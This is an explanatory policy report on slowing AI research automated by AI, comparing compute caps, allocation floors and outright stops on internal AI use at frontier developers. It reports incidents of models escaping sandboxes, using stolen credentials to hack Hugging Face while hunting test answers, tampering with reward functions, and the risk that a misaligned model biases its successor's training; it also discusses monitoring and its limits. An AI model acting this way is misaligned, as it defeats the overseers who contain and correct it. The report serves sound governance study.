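# Capping the compute for internal AI research instead of stopping internal AI use

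## What AI does inside an AI developer, and what could be limited

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. They sell chatbots, coding assistants and access to models over the internet, but they also rely heavily on models in their own work. Their engineers and researchers use them to write code, run experiments and prepare data for the next model, and often have versions that nobody outside the company can use yet. This is called internal use, and it worries people because if models do much of the work of building better models, progress could become too fast for anyone to check the results.

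One response is a full stop, which bans all AI, or only frontier models, from doing AI research inside the developer. Another allows internal use but limits it, usually through a compute cap, which restricts how much computing capacity the developer may use to make better models, or for some part of that work.

### Training, inference and internal use

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, and training is the process of setting them. The model first predicts each next fragment in an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the numbers after every error to reduce it. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks with results that a grader can score, such as repairing a bug, and the program adjusts the numbers to favour behaviour that scored well. Inference is running the trained model to get output. Customers use inference when they ask a chatbot a question,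 as do the developer's engineers when they ask the same model to fix a training script.

Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning, because the model uses inference to produce the attempts that are graded. A developer doing such a run is therefore also running inference on a huge scale, and a ban on all "internal inference" would stop modern training along with internal coding assistants.

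Both activities use the same stock of chips. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and the speed of computing in FLOP per second. Analysts often measure a whole company's capacity more coarsely, as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. One H100 is rated at about 2,000 trillion low-precision operations a second.

### Where internal inference goes

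The dispute centres on research agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads files, issues commands and uses the results to choose its next step, for minutes or for many hours. A developer can run as many copies of an agent at once as it has chips for.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives unusually concrete examples of this work. In one, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tried one setting after another, found the obscure debugging flag behind the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same job would take a person two to three days. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a human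 four years, and most likely no human would ever have done it.

Agents also run experiments. Anthropic gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, the agents designed every experiment themselves. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

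Other internal inference is less visible. Developers use models to write synthetic data, meaning text or worked solutions that later models train on, and to generate rollouts, the practice attempts used in reinforcement learning. They also run models to test them, and tests with tasks that last hours can use a lot of compute. Other models monitor model traffic and flag misuse. Anthropic also uses an automated reviewer to check proposed changes to its code. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Staff also use models for ordinary office work, such as finance.

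Which items on that list count as AI research depends on the definition, and definitions differ. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for how developers could report and limit their compute, class evaluations, coding agents and rollouts as internal inference and list log monitoring separately. Calero (2026), in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, treats synthetic data and the finance department as hard cases. He counts compute as research if the company controls it and the outputs benefit research "in some way". This clearly includes synthetic data, but it is uncertain whether it includes the finance department's compute, which could benefit research by helping to budget for the research cluster.

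### How a developer's compute divides

Research compute is all the compute a developer uses to make better models. It includes agent inference, which runs the AI agents that work on research, and experiment compute, which is used for the trial training runs and tests that those agents and human researchers design. The rest goes to generating data and to the final training runs that produce models for release. Outside research, the largest use of compute is serving customers.

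Outsiders can roughly estimate how AI developers split their compute between research and customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, after giving research a larger share in 2024. For Anthropic in 2025, it takes a figure of $4.1 billion for research and training compute from press reports. It calculates about $2.7 billion for customers from revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which leaves 60% of revenue as the cost of inference. By this estimate, research and training made up about 60% of Anthropic's total compute spending.

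Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, a tenth, went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments (trial runs at increasing sizes, to see whether an idea holds up), synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Calero relies on this ratio but acknowledges that the evidence is thin, since it is one estimate for one company in one year, with some support from the financial disclosures of smaller Chinese developers. If the ratio is even roughly right, a rule that covers only the big final runs misses about nine-tenths of research compute.

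None of these estimates separates agent inference from experiment compute, which is the split that would matter most here. All of them describe 2024 or 2025, before agents did as much of the work as they do now. Dean and Larsen offer a sample disclosure, with hypothetical figures to illustrate the format, in which 64% of a developer's compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% to customers, 2% to customer traffic that feeds back into training, 4% to misuse monitors and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. The sample also includes agent inference in the 64% instead of listing it separately.

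Shares are also misleading because total compute spending is growing so fast. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Combined with the $5 billion research estimate, these figures suggest that research fell from about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending to about half, even as research spending grew from $5 billion to about $8 billion. This comparison is approximate because the figures come from different estimates. A cap at half of total spending would have permitted that growth, while a cap at $5 billion would have prevented it. OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, so the difference between the two kinds of cap will grow.

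### The feedback loop

The reason to single out research agents, when customers also run enormous numbers of agents, is that their output comes back as a better model. Roughly:

1. A developer finishes a model and gives its own staff access, often before any customer has it.
2. The model writes code and runs experiments faster than its predecessor could, so the same staff test more ideas.
3. Some of the ideas work. They yield better training methods, better data, or cheaper inference, which lets the same chips run more copies.
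4. The developer trains the next model with these improvements and gets more capability from each unit of compute.
5. The new model takes over a larger part of the work, and the cycle starts again.

The most extreme form of internal AI use is what Anthropic and others call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic writes that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. In an intelligence explosion, each round of self-improvement speeds up the next, and progress accelerates rapidly. Recursive self-improvement doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because good ideas may get harder to find faster than models get better at finding them.

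The parts of a process that haven't been sped up also limit how fast the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, the other 20 stay the same, and the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. If the AI were infinitely fast, the project would still take 20 days. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code.

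Compute may also be the bottleneck, since an agent can think of an experiment in seconds, but running it can occupy thousands of chips for a week. If AI systems eventually take over all the research, Anthropic expects its pace to depend on how much compute is available and on the discovery of more efficient algorithms. That expectation is a major reason why people who want to slow the loop of AI improving AI look to compute first.

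### How far the loop has turned

Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent guessed that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because the evaluation group METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps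 them. Both figures measure people's output, not how much faster the models themselves improve, which is what a cap is supposed to affect.

Anthropic tests the research skill of each new Claude release by giving it the code that trains a small model and asking it to make that code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. These results show that the models are strong at a task whose goal and success metric are fixed in advance, but Anthropic warns against reading them as a speedup of real training.

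Deciding what to try next is the harder skill. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models for the next step, showing them only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the human had the better next step. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, against 51% for the best model of the previous November. On 127 other moments, where the human's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the models often improve on a researcher's mistakes but seldom on good decisions, which fits Anthropic's view that humans still have the advantage in choosing problems and directions.

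These are a developer's figures about itself, and it has a stake in the subject. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, takes "closing the loop" to be the core of the company's business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails to close it. Its chief executive nevertheless wants the loop to run more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

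### Why limits came up in 2026

Calls to slow AI down go back years. In 2023, for example, an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest training runs. In the summer of 2026, the people who run the research began calling for a slowdown too.

One cause was an accident that OpenAI disclosed on July 21. Two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was running on them. The incident began with OpenAI's internal use of the models, and no customer had any part in it.

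*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, appeared a week later. Its signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that society may then need "the option to buy time". Their only request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance ..." to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means deliberately slowing the advance of capabilities, without necessarily halting it.

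The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on July 28 (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were more than 1,200.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the statement's signatories, told Nolan that they want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support it, but "they don't want a pause." The statement does not ask any company to slow down now, name a cap or a trigger, or propose ending the internal use of AI. The signatories are asking a government because any company that slows down alone risks losing its place to one that does not. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*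 describes this problem alongside the fear in Washington of ceding the lead to China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development.

People agree on the word "pacing" far more than on what it means. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote in November that "no one knows what that means" or how to implement it, and warned that without worked-out mechanisms policymakers would adopt a flawed one.

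### What a rule could limit

A rule could cap research compute directly, either all of it or only the part that runs agents. It could also set an allocation floor, a minimum share of compute that must go to a stated use, and so cap the compute left for everything else. One option in *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would reserve 70% of a developer's compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving 5% for everything that improves capabilities. A floor of 100% for customers would amount to a pause.

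A rule could limit the number of AI copies working at once without limiting experiments. It could instead limit which models may be used. The AI Futures Project suggests a waiting period under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier may work on AI research, so that the newest system can't immediately help build its successor. Or a rule could limit tasks, for example by barring AI from designing training methods while still letting it test software and answer the finance department's questions. A full stop is a limit on models or tasks set to zero.

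These limits constrain a developer in different ways. If the number of copies is capped, the developer can give each copy more compute to think with. If only older models are allowed, but in unlimited numbers, they may still do a great deal of routine coding. A cap on total research compute lets the developer divide it between agents and experiments, and it will choose the mix that slows its progress least.

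Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a developer can evade nearly any of these restrictions by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. A waiting period doesn't limit compute directly, but an inspector enforcing one still has to know what all of the developer's chips are running, because a single unlisted cluster could host the forbidden model.

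So each proposed limit has to slow progress even after the developer rearranges its work around it, and someone outside the company has to be able to check that the developer is complying.

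## The case for stopping internal use outright

Stopping internal use outright sets the permitted amount of AI research by AI at zero, which is easier to defend than any other limit. The AI Futures Project offers its shares of compute for customers and safety research only as examples, and its nine-month waiting period only as a best guess. Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a cap on research compute but leaves its level open. Companies would lobby over each of these figures, and they know far more about their own research than any regulator does. They could also reopen the argument with every new model.

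A stop could also spare the regulator from having to classify research, if it covers all of the work. Many limits require someone to decide whether a job improves capabilities or safety. The AI Futures Project expects this to be very difficult, because the company knows more than the inspector and most research will probably improve both.

A model used for AI research could also tamper with its successor. It may write training code, produce data that the successor learns from, and build the graders that score the successor's behaviour. If the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend, it could tilt the data and the graders slightly towards those goals. The successor might then inherit them and be better at hiding them. Taking AI out of the research removes this danger, but halving the number of copies doesn't, because a few copies in the right place may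 be enough.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some reason to take this case seriously. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real reinforcement learning environments (sets of practice tasks with graders) in which a model could score well by cheating. In later simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It would also tamper with its own reward function, the code that scores it. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same cybersecurity simulations, and none misbehaved to the same degree. So the experiment is evidence that flawed training can produce this behavior, but only weak evidence that the models now doing research would behave this way.

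Anthropic also admits to ordinary mistakes, which suggest that a deliberate fault might get through too. In some training runs, it accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it works hard to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide its real thinking. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

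Developers rely heavily on monitoring to catch such behaviour. Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build new safeguards. But he did not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term answer to models that keep trying to get around their restrictions and keep getting better at it.

### Three versions of a full stop

The strictest version bans all AI from AI research. Taken literally, it would also end reinforcement learning, so a workable rule would need exceptions for training and testing. Staff would write their own code again, but they could still use every chip the company owns for experiments they designed themselves.

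A milder version bans internal use of frontier models only. Engineers keep their older coding assistants and the company loses less, but someone has to define which models count as frontier models. The AI Futures Project considers a fixed capability ceiling and thinks a single country could impose one only if the ceiling were fairly high, which would leave some very capable models in use.

Both bans need an inspector who can decide whether a model's work counts as AI research. That can be hard, since a coding agent that makes customer inference cheaper also makes research agents cheaper to run. Both bans therefore lose much of the simplicity that makes a stop attractive.

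The AI Futures Project's first option, published in August 2026, regulates chips instead of tasks. Every chip must either serve outside customers or stand idle. This would end frontier training, experiments and internal agents together, and inspectors would only have to check whether a chip is serving a real customer. The group thinks the US government could impose such a pause with essentially no preparation. It regards the option as a stopgap until rules that let training resume are ready, and would skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seemed far enough away.

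Even this version leaves a good deal open. The AI Futures Project names two main gaps:

- **Stockpiled data.** Before the stop begins, a company can run its models flat out to generate training data and store the results for later. This weakens the argument about successors as well, since the stockpile would be the work of the very model that the stop was meant to keep away from the next one.
- **Human work on efficiency.** Engineers can go on finding ways to serve more customers with each chip. When the stop ends, the same methods let the company run more research agents on the same hardware.

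A developer could also get around a ban on internal use through its customers. A friendly company could buy inference, use it to generate data or practice attempts, and send the results back. The developer could also train on its customers' conversation logs. The AI Futures Project, which proposes a less strict customer floor, would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data, and a 100% floor would need the same promises. Staff might also rent a rival's model for their research, which a rule about the company's own chips would not prevent. Calero's definition of research compute would cover this because it includes spending on access to other companies' models.

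### What developers have paused so far

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 were all partial, but they show which parts of the work a developer can suspend and how soon it wants to resume them.

OpenAI's earlier delays affected only release. It withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and delayed GPT-4 for seven months of testing. The newsletter mtslive describes August 2026 as the first time the company announced restrictions on internal deployment and further training.

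OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes those restrictions, which followed the Hugging Face break-in. Immediately after the break-in, the company partly stopped internal use by pausing frontier-model inference in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, as were many training and evaluation jobs for Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities.

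OpenAI had committed to some of this in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal safety policy, required it to pause development of a model that reached the "Critical" threshold (Fortune, 2026). But the pause was narrow, and OpenAI stressed in its newsletter that it had not paused all research, all training or any customer products across the board.

The September halt went further, pausing training, evaluation and all inference with tools on OpenAI's latest models. It followed an incident on September 20, when an agent on a search task got around the network restrictions on its sandbox and reached a public chatbot outside. According to 吴 (2026), *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a Chinese state television report, OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and they ended the training job after two and a half hours. KSL's *OpenAI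 resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* confirms that OpenAI later resumed activities including internal use of its most advanced models.

Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练* dates the restart of reinforcement learning and internal inference to October 1, eleven days after the incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, places the decision to halt just hours after a disclosure on September 25, so the pause would have lasted about six days. OpenAI said at the time that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

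On September 28 OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

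Anthropic stopped less, and it reported no halt to its staff's use of models, though it extended monitoring to most internal agents. In mid-August it said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and had suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by August 31. In April it had also frozen all changes to its production environments for about a month and pulled more than 10% of them for repair.

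The September halt comes closest to a ban on frontier models in AI research, and it suggests that a large developer can take its newest models out of service at short notice. It provides little evidence of how much such a ban would slow research, because it was short and also stopped training. OpenAI also chose for itself when to stop and restart. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the summer's pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

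### Amodei's objection

Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow AI down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

His objection covers more than internal use. A company that banned AI from its research would still be developing AI, using human researchers. The objection applies fully to the AI Futures Project's first option, which stops frontier training, but only partly to the two bans on using AIs as researchers.

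The argument from benefits is also weaker against that first option than it looks. Customers would keep the models they have, and might get more computing capacity than before, because research would no longer compete for the chips. They would lose the benefits of models not yet trained. For someone who hopes, as Amodei does, that AI will speed up medicine, a long delay would be a serious loss, but a delay of a few months might be a much smaller one.

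Whether a stop is feasible depends on who has to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally at certain danger thresholds. PC Gamer quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. This is a good argument against one developer stopping alone, but it is much weaker against a law that binds every American developer, although competition from China would remain. Politics is another obstacle. In September Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

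Amodei's third reason comes with an exception. If Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, he writes, "we would stop". He and the advocates of a full stop therefore disagree partly about how much doubt over a model's goals should be enough to end its internal use, and about whether the company that built the model should decide.

### Losing AI's help with safety

Stopping internal use outright could also remove the models that help make AI safer. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI's October account of the repairs, describes using its strongest models to attack its new containment and find weaknesses. Anthropic likewise uses unreleased models to probe its sandboxes. A strict ban on internal use would have taken these tools away from the people fixing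 the problem.

A stop could exempt safety work. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it moved safety and alignment jobs to its more secure systems first. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its proposed limits on which models may do AI research, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse. With exemptions, an inspector would again have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, which a stop was supposed to make unnecessary. Security testing and monitoring seem easier to distinguish from capabilities research than alignment research does, since an inspector can see whether a model is attacking a sandbox or reading another model's logs.

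AI-assisted safety research could also move outside the developer. Under the AI Futures Project's first option, independent safety researchers could still buy inference from the best released models. But they couldn't use the developer's chips to train experimental models, and outsiders who wanted to improve capabilities could buy the same inference.

Advocates of a stop can also question how much AI's help is worth. If a model might be misaligned, people have most reason to distrust its alignment research. They can trust it more to find holes in a sandbox, because an engineer can confirm that a hole exists. This favours a limit on tasks rather than a full stop, with AI still used for security work that has checkable results but barred from designing its successor's training.

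### When Calero would accept a pause

Calero generally prefers limits that tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. He thinks time is most valuable in a "critical window" just before dangerous capabilities arrive, when researchers can study something close to the real danger and AI can help them most. Pausing too early uses up time when it is less valuable and delays learning when the window will come. It can also build up an overhang, unused potential that speeds progress once the pause ends.

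He nevertheless accepts that a pause could be right under any of four conditions. The first is that harm rises so suddenly with capability that a small further step could be disastrous. The second is that preparation doesn't become much more productive as the danger gets closer, which removes the reason to save time for later. The third is that there are no good warning signs, so even a developer moving slowly could reach dangerous capabilities without noticing. The fourth is that preparation takes so long that even slow progress would not leave enough time.

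Calero's account of misalignment comes close to meeting the first condition. He recommends a hard cap for it, on top of a tax, because he thinks misalignment either causes a catastrophe or doesn't. As for warning signs, OpenAI's tests flagged Astra's hacking ability before release, but the evidence was preliminary, and the company was already running the model inside its research systems. Such a warning could be enough to hold back a release but come too late to keep a model out of internal research.

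The second condition depends on how valuable AI's help would be. Anyone who expects capable models to greatly speed up alignment research has a reason to continue development until those models exist. Someone who expects to be unable to trust that research has much less reason to delay stopping.

Calero treats pausing and slowing as different degrees of the same measure. He suggests that the best policy may be to slow down as a critical window approaches, pause completely for a while during it, and then let capabilities grow slowly again.

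## The case for capping compute

A regulator can set a compute cap anywhere between zero and the amount a developer now uses for research, so a cap suits people who want to slow AI research gradually. The developer can keep using its newest model on any research task, as long as its total research compute stays under the cap. An inspector has to separate research from other uses of the chips, but doesn't have to decide which models are too capable or which tasks are too dangerous to give to an AI.

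Advocates choose compute mainly because people can count it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, makes this argument in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He writes that software spreads across borders at almost no cost, whereas large amounts of compute, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and hard to produce.

A compute rule also leaves officials little room for favouritism. The AI Futures Project points out that it would apply to every frontier company equally, whereas a government could pressure risk assessors to punish a company it dislikes. The group regards compute as an imperfect stand-in for danger, and thinks limits on assessed risk would ultimately work better but take longer to prepare.

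*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare fixed compute shares with a ceiling on risk. In the model, fixed compute shares determine how late each new capability arrives, but the remaining risk depends on how much safety research achieves. A ceiling on risk limits the danger but does not limit the delay, which could last years if safety research is unproductive.

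A compute cap would also slow research immediately. For that reason, Lifland and Dean, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), would ideally combine a percentage cap with a waiting period for new models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, they judge the cap about as good as the waiting period, or slightly better.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's allocation floors reserve 70% of a developer's compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. The remaining 5% has to cover experiments, training runs and research agents. A developer could also meet the safety floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

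A customer floor of 95% would leave the same 5%. The group prefers two floors because they also determine how the chips taken from capabilities research are used. Serving customers brings in revenue, so the rule costs companies less, and some safety research needs a lot of compute. The group would have the government measure how fast capabilities advance and adjust the floors accordingly.

The customer floor works only if serving customers doesn't become a way to do research, so the group adds bans on buying AI-generated data and on training on customer data. Without the first ban, a developer could have a friendly company produce its training data, and the developer's accounts would show the compute as customer service.

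The second ban also covers anything else that developers retain from outsiders' use of their models. It closes a potentially larger gap, because a coding agent's work for a customer can be useful training material. If a developer with 100 units of compute used 70 for customer inference and trained on a tenth of the output, 7 units would be producing data for its next model, which is more than the 5 units it may use for capabilities.

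Dean and Larsen's more recent proposal, which caps the capabilities share directly, appears to treat customer data differently, by counting customer traffic that feeds training toward the cap. In their example of a developer before any slowdown, capabilities work takes 66% of compute, which matches the 64% for capabilities research plus the 2% that serves customers and also feeds training. In their example of a slowed developer, the total is 20%. Counting this traffic toward the cap lets a developer learn from some of its customers, but an auditor then has to know exactly which conversations the developer trained on. A ban on training on customer data is simpler to state, although the auditor still has to check that none of it reaches the training runs.

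### Publishing safety research instead of classifying it

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project proposes that they check whether the company has published the work it counts towards the safety floor.

The publication requirement reduces what a company gains by cheating. If a developer uses its safety compute to find a cheaper way to train models, it pays for all the chips but has to publish the method, so its competitors benefit for free. It would do better to use its 5% allowance for that work and keep the result secret. Publication also makes flagrant abuse easy for outsiders to notice.

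Publishing such work removes its private advantage, but the work can still advance AI. If a published safety method also makes training more efficient, every developer can adopt it, including developers in countries without the floors. Some of this progress is unavoidable, because good safety research can improve capabilities even when nobody is trying to cheat.

The rule could also make safety research less useful. Experiments on a company's best model may involve code and algorithms it wants to keep from rivals. If it has to publish everything, it may study an older or simpler system instead, and the findings may not carry over to the model people are worried about.

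The AI Futures Project is unsure how best to balance these problems, and suggests starting with a small trial:

1. The safety floor begins at about 5%, low enough that little would go wrong if companies spent all of it on capabilities.
2. Companies publish the results of all work on that compute. They also publish the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture.
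3. Researchers can ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any capabilities progress gets published.
4. The regulator adjusts the rules until the work produces enough safety progress and not too much capabilities progress. Then it raises the floor, for example to 25%.

The group considers it a competitive alternative to let companies keep their safety research private. Auditors would confirm the research's purpose and estimate how much each company would gain by using any capabilities insights in its best models. The floor would depend on that gain. This would protect trade secrets and let researchers study the best models, but it would also bring back much of the expert judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

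### How large the cut would be

A developer with 100 units of compute might spend 60 on research (an assumed figure) and 40 on customers. Under the floors, customers get 70 units and published safety research gets 25, which leaves 5 for capabilities, a 12-fold cut from 60.

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the effective cut to be that large. It assumes that safety research will advance capabilities as much as another 5 units of capabilities research would. The developer then has the equivalent of 10 units, and the cut is 6-fold. The result depends heavily on this assumption, as other values for the leak show:

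| Safety compute that in effect advances capabilities | Effective capabilities compute | Cut from 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 12-fold |
| 5 of 25 units (the AI Futures Project's assumption) | 10 | 6-fold |
| 10 of 25 units | 15 | 4-fold |
| All 25 units | 30 | 2-fold |

Nobody has measured the leak, meaning how much safety research also advances capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tests fixed compute shares under 13 different assumptions about how safety research works. In one of the main cases, not knowing whether safety work also advanced capabilities could raise the chance of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with an informed choice. Learning whether safety research was unproductive didn't reduce that worst-case increase. These numbers come from an assumed scenario, but they suggest that a trial of the safety floor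 should measure the leak first.

The size of the cuts also depends on the starting share. With OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025, the cuts would be 10-fold and 5-fold. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Starting from 73 units, the cuts would be about 15-fold and 7-fold, although the 73% includes free users and all internal use as well as research.

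Some of the original 60 units would already go to safety. Anthropic estimates that safety research used about 6% of its research compute, based on rough labels on a single week of work in 2026. At that rate, the developer in the example would start with 3.6 units of safety research, and the floor of 25 units would raise that about sevenfold.

The trial version would be much weaker. With a customer floor of 70% and a safety floor of 5%, the developer would still have 25 units for capabilities, a 2.4-fold cut. The regulator could fix this by raising the customer floor to 90% until the safety floor goes up. These ratios describe compute, and progress would probably slow by a good deal less.

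Customers' compute in the example rises from 40 units to 70, so the floors also assume that customers can use the extra compute. Gan reports that demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded its capacity, and that the company treats its chips as a single pool and can move them between research and customers. But the same filing warns that leased infrastructure may prove poorly suited to the company's needs. Any chips that customers don't use would have to sit idle or go to published safety research.

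Gan also compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In his baseline model, once research uses more than about 64% of a developer's compute, slowing it slightly harms customers less than rationing them further, so research is the better source. Anthropic's 2026 accounts would put its research share above that threshold, but the true share could be below it. The threshold also changes a lot if customers value extra service differently than he assumes.

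### Calero's cap, tax and backstop

Calero would restrict research compute directly and let companies decide how to use the rest. His scheme, published in June 2026, would cap the total research compute each company may use in a year. Below the cap, a company would pay a tax that rises with the amount it uses. A separate cap would limit the compute in any single training run.

In a hypothetical example, a company with a cap of 100 units pays no tax on the first 40 units, a low tax on the next 30 and a steep tax on the last 30. The tax-free part would spare small companies. Near the cap, each extra experiment would have to be worth both the chips it uses and the steep tax.

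The limit on single runs backs up the yearly cap. If final training runs normally take a tenth of research compute, a developer could stop experimenting and put its whole yearly allowance into one run ten times the usual size. This would comply with the yearly cap but might still produce a large jump in capability from scale alone. The run limit would also take effect sooner, because it restricts the next model immediately, while cutting experiments reduces the supply of new methods and affects models only later. It also helps against false accounting, because one enormous training run is harder to disguise as customer inference than thousands of small experiments.

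Companies could earn a larger research allowance by winning approval for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that they can manage faster progress safely. This would give developers that want more compute for capabilities a commercial reason to invest in safety. However, somebody would have to decide what makes a system safe enough before approving a safety case, which brings back some of the difficulty that a cap is supposed to avoid. Experts disagree on that question, which is one of Calero's reasons for preferring a general slowdown. But the decision would matter less than under a licensing system, because a company whose case failed could still do research up to the ordinary cap.

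Calero acknowledges that a cap on each company creates other problems. A developer could split itself into several companies, so the regulator would have to add up the compute of related firms. The cap would also restrict only the leaders, letting the companies behind them catch up. And because developers learn from one another's published work, the whole field could keep advancing even if every company obeyed its limit.

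### When a cap works better than a tax

A cap fixes how much research companies do but leaves the cost uncertain, while a tax fixes the price of additional research but not how much companies do. Calero therefore prefers a cap where harm jumps at some threshold and a tax where harm rises smoothly.

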